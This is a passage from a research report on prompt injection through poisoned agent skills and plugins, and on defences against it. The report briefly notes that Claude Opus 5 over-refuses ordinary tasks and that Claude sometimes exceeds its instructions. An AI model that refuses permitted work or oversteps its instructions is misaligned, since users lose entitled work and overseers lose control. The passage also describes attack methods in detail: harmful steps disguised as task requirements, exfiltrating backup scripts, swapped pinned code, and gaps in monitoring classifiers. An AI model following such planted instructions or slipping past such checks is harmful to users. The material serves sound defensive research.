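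In *SkillHarm*, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of harness for fixed attacks, but not for self-changing ones. In OpenCode, fixed attacks succeeded 76.1% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 35.1% against Opus 4.7, a gap of 41 percentage points. Moving each model from its own developer's harness to OpenCode changed its rate by 8 to 10 points. For self-changing attacks, the same move changed the rates by 19 to 30 points, and the gap between the two models in OpenCode was 10.5 points. Injection training may explain the differences between the models' rates, but the models also differ in many other ways.

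When an agent never opens the poisoned file, the attack fails and resistance looks better than it is. Unopened files therefore can't explain high attack success rates, but they can make training look more effective than it was if the trained agent opens fewer files or does less work. Yang and colleagues found explicit safety refusals in only 1.99% of runs, so most failed attacks in their test were weak evidence of resistance.

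Tests of ordinary tasks can partly reveal whether a model resists injections through general caution. On AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents must change their plans in response to harmless information, Chen, Peng and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% of tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%. They attribute much of Opus 5's lower score to excessive refusals. Opus 5 had done better than GPT-5.5 on Gray Swan's injection benchmark, and some of that advantage may come from the same caution.

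### Experiments that isolate transfer

A high attack success rate in a trained model doesn't show what the training contributed. If attacks through skills succeed 50% of the time, the rate before training might have been 95%, in which case training helped a great deal, or 50%, in which case it did nothing. Measuring transfer requires four rates: *D*₀ and *D*₁ for attacks in data before and after training, and *S*₀ and *S*₁ for attacks in skills. One simple measure is

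transfer = (1 − *S*₁/*S*₀) / (1 − *D*₁/*D*₀)

This divides the proportional reduction for skills by the proportional reduction for data. A value of 1 means training helped equally with both, and 0 means none of the benefit carried over to skills. Tests of commercial models usually provide only *D*₁ and *S*₁, often from different attacks.

The same measure also applies to other kinds of transfer, such as from one tool to another. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks that misused the email tool but not the calendar tool. The success rate of the strongest attack method fell by 46.3% for email and 5.4% for the calendar, a transfer value of about 0.12. Resistance can therefore fail to carry over even between two ordinary tools, although the rates before training come from an older model, Gemini 2.0.

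#### The same attack in different channels

*LivePI* comes close to placing the same attacks in different channels. Zhao and colleagues combined ten attack techniques with five malicious goals and used the same combinations in email, a to-do file on the user's computer and a public post on a code-sharing site. All three kinds of text reached the model as tool results.

| Model | Email (%) | Local file (%) | Public post (%) |
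|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 20 | 34 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 30 | 20 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| GLM-5 | 6 | 50 | 0 |

For four of the five models, the local file was the most dangerous channel. These models seem to have treated a file on the user's own computer as more trustworthy than a stranger's post, even though both had the same label. An installed skill is also a local file, and the agent has a reason to follow it, which may partly explain why skills are dangerous. However, the user's request differed between channels, and each rate comes from only 50 attacks.

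*ASPI* (2026) studies agents that ask users to clarify ambiguous requests, and compares attacks in user messages with attacks in tool results. While the agent was carrying out a task, attacks in tool results almost never succeeded against the strongest models. Attacks in user messages succeeded against the same models more than 60% to 80% of the time. These models therefore distinguished sharply between the two channels, as they are trained to do.

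The gap shrank when the attack arrived in the answer to a question the agent had asked, even though that answer came back through a tool, like other tool results. Claude Opus 4.7 resisted attacks in ordinary tool results but did worse here, so the label alone doesn't determine how a model responds. Resistance seems to weaken when the agent is looking for instructions to act on. An agent that opens a skill is also looking for instructions, but the study didn't test this with skills.

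#### The same model before and after training

IH-Challenge compares GPT-5-Mini before and after training. The trained model correctly handled 95% of conflicts between system and user messages, up from 84%, and 95% of conflicts between developer and user messages, up from 83%. On conflicts between system and developer messages, it stayed at 86%. The improvement carried over to new conversations, but in this test only when the model had to overrule the user message. Such training may protect less against poisoned skills, because harnesses often load skill descriptions into the system prompt, where the model has learned to expect legitimate instructions. However, the result comes from a single internal test, and conflicts between system and developer messages may be harder for other reasons.

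Training also gave uneven protection against attacks in tool results. The trained model resisted every attack in OpenAI's internal test of agent injections, but on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark that includes injections in tool output, its resistance rose only from 88% to 91%. Guo and colleagues don't report a test on poisoned skills or tool descriptions.

*SecPO* reports the experiment closest to a test of transfer to skills. Chen, Peng and colleagues compared three versions of Qwen3.6-27B: one without injection training, one trained with Meta SecAlign and one trained with their own method. Both trained versions learned from the same 19,157 ordinary tasks, none involving an agent. For the new method, an automated attacker made 240 attempts per example to find the most effective injection. The team also changed the loss so that it no longer kept the model's behavior on injected inputs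 close to that of the vulnerable original.

They then tested all three versions on agent tasks. AgentDojo's fixed attacks arrive in tool results, while *DTap*'s attacks can come through tools, skills and the environment.

| Test | No injection training | Meta SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, fixed attacks (%) | 26.9 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| *DTap*, 1,838 indirect attacks (%) | 50.8 | 45.9 | 7.6 |

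From AgentDojo to *DTap*, the transfer value is about 0.11 for Meta SecAlign and 0.85 for SecPO. Meta SecAlign, the older method, almost eliminated simple attacks but did little against stronger and more varied ones. SecPO's resistance carried over well, although neither method used agent tasks in training. SecPO also resisted instructions written in images, despite training only on text. Within 1,600 attempts, these attacks triggered a malicious tool call in 96% of cases for the untrained model, 77% for Meta SecAlign and none for SecPO.

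Injection training doesn't have to transfer poorly, since better attacks and a better loss made a large difference. But the experiment doesn't establish how well resistance carries over to skills, because the *DTap* result combines all the channels and about 30% of the cases use more than one. Skills could account for a disproportionate share of the attacks that still succeed.

The team also put everything an attacker could have altered in a role for untrusted data. Commercial harnesses don't label skills that way, because the model is supposed to follow them. If a harness did, a model trained to ignore instructions in that role might also ignore the skill's legitimate ones. The trained model completed 74.5% of the users' tasks during the attacks, up from 65.8% without injection training, but this doesn't show whether it could still follow a skill the task depended on.

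The attacks that still worked resemble those in poisoned skills. Many presented the harmful action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one, according to a README, the project's tests required a helper program that used MD5, an insecure hash function. The agent wrote and ran the program and also completed the user's request. The agent completed the user's task in 75 of the 140 successful *DTap* attacks.

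#### Training on poisoned skills

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on poisoned skills or tool descriptions and then tested it on unseen ones. None appears to report *S*₀ and *S*₁ separately for skills before and after injection training, either. Such an experiment would need to include both legitimate and poisoned skills, and to test the same instruction under policies that authorize it and policies that forbid it. Otherwise, a model could score well by ignoring all skills.

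## What protections outside the model add

Because training leaves agents open to many poisoned skills, users also depend on protections that don't rely on the model's judgment, some applied before installation and others while the agent runs. The presentation skill that Schmotz and colleagues altered, whose backup script uploads the slides to an attacker, is a hard case for all these protections.

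### How many published skills are malicious

Estimates of how many skills are vulnerable depend heavily on what researchers count. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 31,132 skills collected from two marketplaces in December 2025 and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them. Its definition of a vulnerability covers malicious code, careless code and patterns that merely could enable harm, such as installing a library without specifying its version. High-severity patterns, such as hidden instructions or code that collects passwords, appeared in 5.2% of the skills. On hand-labeled skills, 86.7% of the detector's alarms were correct, and it found 82.5% of the real vulnerabilities. Correcting for both kinds of error changes the 26.1% estimate only slightly, to about 27% (26.1% × 0.867 / 0.825).

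A month later, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, counted only skills with confirmed malicious behavior. They scanned 98,380 skills from the same two marketplaces and ran the 4,287 suspicious ones in isolated containers, with fake passwords as bait. Of these, 762 showed warning signs when run, and manual review confirmed 157 skills as malicious, or 0.16% of all those scanned. One actor who imitated known brands had published more than half of the malicious skills. The marketplaces removed all 157 after the team reported them.

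The rate of high-severity patterns is more than 30 times the confirmed rate of 0.16%. The pattern rate overstates the danger because legitimate security tools contain many of these patterns. The confirmed rate is probably too low because the team never ran the 94,093 skills that passed the first scan, and it stopped each container after 60 seconds.

ClawHub, a skill marketplace for the personal agent OpenClaw, was much worse. In early February 2026, the security company Koi checked all 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones (11.9%). Of these, 335 belonged to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. The documentation for those 335 skills included instructions to install a supposed prerequisite, which was malware that could steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. By 16 February, Koi had counted 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700.

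The fake prerequisite also appears in 607 of the 703 ClawHub skills in *MalSkillBench*. Criminals who can spread ordinary malware this way have less need for the subtle instructions that researchers test. That could change if scanners and models get better at catching ordinary malware.

### Scanners and test runs

A scanner examines a skill's files before installation. Some scanners match the files against rules, such as one for code that reads a password file and contacts an outside address. Others use a language model to judge the files, and many do both. Scanners also differ in what they read. *SkillScreen* (2026) scores only a skill's Markdown text, so it can't detect behavior that exists only in a bundled script. It sends high-scoring skills to a human reviewer.

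Scanning takes few resources, but disguised malicious skills often pass, as many did in *SkillHarm*. After ClawHavoc, ClawHub added automatic scanning and began blocking flagged skills. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills available for download between February and May 2026. One of them gave financial advice and always recommended products through links that earned its publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time from an outside server. A malware scanner can detect little in such a skill because the harm is in the advice.

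A verdict on whether a skill is malicious also doesn't cover how much the skill could do. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) cites a comparison of three scanners on 67,453 skill versions, in which Koc and colleagues observe that a harmless skill can still be risky if it grants the agent too much authority. A skill that needs dangerous powers may also be legitimate.

Running a skill gives better evidence than reading it. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillDetonate, which installs a skill in an isolated container and lets an ordinary agent use it. When the agent or a script opens a sensitive file, such as an SSH key, the system returns a unique marker in place of the contents. It then tracks the marker through files, programs and the agent's text, even if a program encodes the data. SkillDetonate flags the skill if marked data goes to an unapproved address, or if the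 skill writes outside permitted folders or runs a program from an untrusted source. If the skill generates new instructions during the run, SkillDetonate passes those to the agent too, to observe their effects.

SkillDetonate detected 97% of the attacks in a benchmark, averaged over original and disguised versions, and raised false alarms on 2% of harmless skills. It detected 87% of 622 real malicious skills. Without tracking the markers, detection hardly changed, but false alarms rose to 16%, because many legitimate skills also read sensitive files or use the network.

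The 2% false-alarm rate comes from three alarms in 150 tests, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 6%. Even 2% would burden a marketplace where malicious skills are rare. Suppose 160 of 100,000 skills are malicious, roughly the confirmed rate in January. SkillDetonate would catch about 139 of them and flag 1,997 harmless skills, so over 93% of its alarms would be false. On ClawHub in early February, where malicious skills were more common, the same rates would have produced about 297 correct alarms and 50 false ones.

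Each test takes about 153 seconds and 14,100 tokens, compared with 21 seconds for Cisco's scanner. That is practical for a one-time check. Testing 100,000 skills would take one machine about 177 days, and a marketplace could split the work across many machines.

Most of the misses on real skills occurred because the agent read the malicious instruction but didn't carry it out, so there was no harmful behavior to observe. Better injection training could therefore make this kind of detector worse, unless the test uses an agent that obeys every instruction, which Ji and colleagues suggest training for this purpose. Other skills did nothing because the attacker's server was offline or the test lacked an account that the skill needed.

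The altered presentation skill might also pass, because SkillDetonate tracks only the files its operator listed as sensitive, and a slide deck is unlikely to be on the list. A test at installation also cannot catch harm that an attacker adds later.

### Pinning, and the flaw in it

Pinning is the usual defense against later changes to a skill or plugin. Git identifies every saved version by a hash, a string computed from its contents. A marketplace can review one version and record its hash, and the agent should then install exactly that version. Red Hat (2026) points out that without a pin, users who reinstall a Claude Code plugin get whatever the project's main branch contains at that moment.

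TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a campaign on the marketplace skills.sh in which attackers copied existing skills, waited for people to install the copies and then added instructions to steal passwords and keys. One family of skills had more than 1.7 million installations, though the number of people affected is unknown.

In September 2026, AIR, the company behind the web-design skill whose linked page changed after installation, disclosed a flaw in how coding agents handle pinned plugin versions. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* explains that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned version but never checked which version they received. An attacker who controlled a plugin's repository could make the request return different code while the pin still looked intact. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background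 by default, so the malicious code could reach people who had already installed a reviewed plugin.

Someone other than the plugin's author can carry out the attack. AIR says other people had taken over the original repositories of 925 skills in use, affecting 134,000 agents by its count. AIR sells a competing marketplace, which it says the flaw did not affect, but the vendors' responses support the main finding. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI fixed the flaw, while Microsoft had not yet fixed it in Copilot. Google had deprecated Gemini CLI and advised users to move to its newer agent, Antigravity.

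GitHub replied that its site blocks the misleading names that the Copilot version of the attack depends on. The researchers answered that Copilot also accepts repositories hosted elsewhere, according to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. A marketplace could accept only GitHub repositories, but this would exclude hosts that the agents officially support and would not protect Gemini CLI, which had a different version of the flaw. The complete fix is for the agent to check that the version it received matches the pinned one.

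Correctly pinning an MCP server to one release can still leave much of its code free to change. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes a server at the security company Corelight that stayed on one release for five weeks but ran with 15 different sets of supporting packages, because the program that started it fetched those packages again whenever it rebuilt its environment. Corelight reviewed 35 MCP servers and found a similar weakness in the recommended installation methods of 23.

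Corelight then froze five servers completely, including their packages, and the installed packages stayed the same through 457 starts over two weeks. But someone has to watch for flaws in frozen code and update it. When the team froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of the 40 were important for security. Pinning also preserves whatever the reviewer missed, so it would keep the malicious line in the presentation skill.

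### Checks while the agent works

Once a user installs a poisoned skill, the harness is the next place to stop it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and pay less attention as they see more of them. Auto mode replaces most of the requests with two automatic checks, one on the text the model receives and one on the actions it tries to take.

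The first check is the injection probe, which responds to tool results that look like attempts to take control of the agent by adding a warning to distrust the content and return to the user's request. The model still receives the content, so it has to act on the warning. This may be one reason probes helped some models much more than others in Anthropic's coding tests.

Anthropic says the probe scans file reads, web pages, shell output and responses from external tools, but doesn't mention skill text or tool descriptions. A SKILL.md file that the model opens like any other file would presumably count as a file read, as would a skill's reference files. But Claude Code normally adds a selected skill to the conversation as a message, and the model receives descriptions of skills and tools before using them. The probe may therefore miss much of the text that contains a poisoned skill or tool's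 instructions. If it did scan that text, it would have to recognize a plausible backup rule as an attack, and a false alarm could discourage the agent from using a legitimate skill. The general warning in *SkillHarm* didn't stop most attacks.

The second check is a classifier, a separate model that judges each risky action before the harness carries it out. It sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes tool results so that an attacker's text can't influence the classifier, and removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. A fast first stage decides whether each action looks safe, and a slower second stage reasons about those that don't. The rules block actions such as sending internal data outside or weakening security settings, unless the user has authorized them.

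This arrangement works well if the agent uploads the slides with a command that names the server. The classifier can then detect an outside address that the user never mentioned, and it should block the upload however reasonable the skill made it sound. If a company does require the backup, the upload would still be blocked until the company added the server to the classifier's list of trusted services. That list records what the organization permits, which a rule based on source does not.

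A script bundled with a skill is harder for the classifier to judge. Anthropic tells the classifier to evaluate code that the agent wrote earlier in the session, but the agent didn't write this script. If the agent reads it, the contents come back as a tool result, which the classifier doesn't receive. The classifier may see only a command to run a file called "backup". It could still block the command as untrusted outside code, but it would have little other evidence. The classifier also doesn't check ordinary edits inside the project folder, because users can review those later, so it wouldn't stop an agent from writing false figures into a report there.

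Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Number of actions | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real cases of Claude exceeding its instructions | 52 | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

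The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. With only 52 real cases, the 17% could plausibly be as low as 9% or as high as 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. None of the three sets tests poisoned skills specifically.

At a false-positive rate of 0.4% per call, a session of 200 calls has about a 55% chance of at least one mistaken block, if the errors are independent. The agent can usually finish the task another way, so most mistakes only lead to a retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code stops and asks the user, or ends the session if nobody is there to ask.

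People don't review commands carefully for long, although careful review might catch more than the classifier does. Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026) reports an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands researchers had planted, while the classifier caught 89%. Anthropic cited the study when it announced that auto mode would become the default on several plans in August.

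The closest equivalents in Codex and Gemini CLI restrict actions and don't look for injected text. Codex runs commands in a sandbox that, by default, blocks network access and limits writes to the working folder and a few temporary locations. It asks the user before going beyond those limits. Gemini CLI asks for confirmation before it changes files or runs commands, and has an optional sandbox, as does Claude Code.

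A sandbox without network access would stop the backup script even if the model, the scanner and the user all missed it. But it would also block legitimate work such as downloading a library, and every exception takes effort to set up. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance for this reason. A sandbox also can't prevent harm that stays within its limits, such as bad code in the user's own project.

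### Deciding in advance what the agent may do

Some systems fix the permitted actions before the model reads anything an attacker could have written. The best known is CaMeL, described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025). It uses two models. The first sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second extracts information from untrusted text but can't call any tools.

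Suppose a user asks the agent to send a document to a colleague whose address is in some meeting notes. The first model writes a program that opens the notes, has the second model find the address, and sends the document there. An instruction in the notes to delete files has no effect, because the program contains no such step. An attacker could still put a false address in the notes. CaMeL therefore records where each piece of data came from and who may receive it, and checks this record against security rules before every tool call. A rule might let the agent send the document only to people who already have access to it.

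On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an agent without the defense. It used almost three times as many tokens on a typical task, and someone has to write its security rules. The guarantee covers only actions, so an attacker can still make the agent produce a misleading summary.

Progent, from Shi, He and colleagues (2025), limits each tool's privileges without changing the agent. A developer or user writes rules about which tools the agent may call and with what inputs, such as allowing email only to addresses within the company. A program, not a model, enforces the rules at every call. In the first version of the paper, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 41.2% to 2.2%, with little loss in completed tasks. A language model can also write the rules from the user's request, which saves work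 but brings back the risk that a model will make a mistake.

Skills create a problem for both designs because a skill is meant to supply instructions that the user's request didn't contain. If CaMeL treats the skill as untrusted data, the skill can't add steps to the program and loses most of its usefulness. If the first model reads the skill before it writes the program, a malicious line can become one of the program's steps. Both papers appeared before Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025, so their results don't measure how much usefulness or security either system would lose with skills.

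Outside protections can still partly help when a poisoned skill shapes the plan, because rules set by the user or the organization still apply. CaMeL could let the skill decide how to edit the slides and still refuse to send them to an unapproved server. In Progent, a presentation skill could have permission to change slides but not to send anything over the network. Liu, Wang and colleagues likewise recommend permission systems that limit what each skill can do. Such rules would also handle the backup line correctly at both companies, allowing the upload at the one that requires it and blocking it at the one that forbids it.

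But someone has to choose the permissions, and the skill's author can't be trusted to do it. A user can probably see that a slide editor doesn't need an SSH key, but may not know whether it needs the network, since some legitimate editors fetch images or save to an online service. Coding agents also do much of their work through a shell, a single tool that can run almost any program. A rule that allows the agent to run Python scripts does little to limit what those scripts do, so limits on tool calls also need a sandbox to restrict the scripts.
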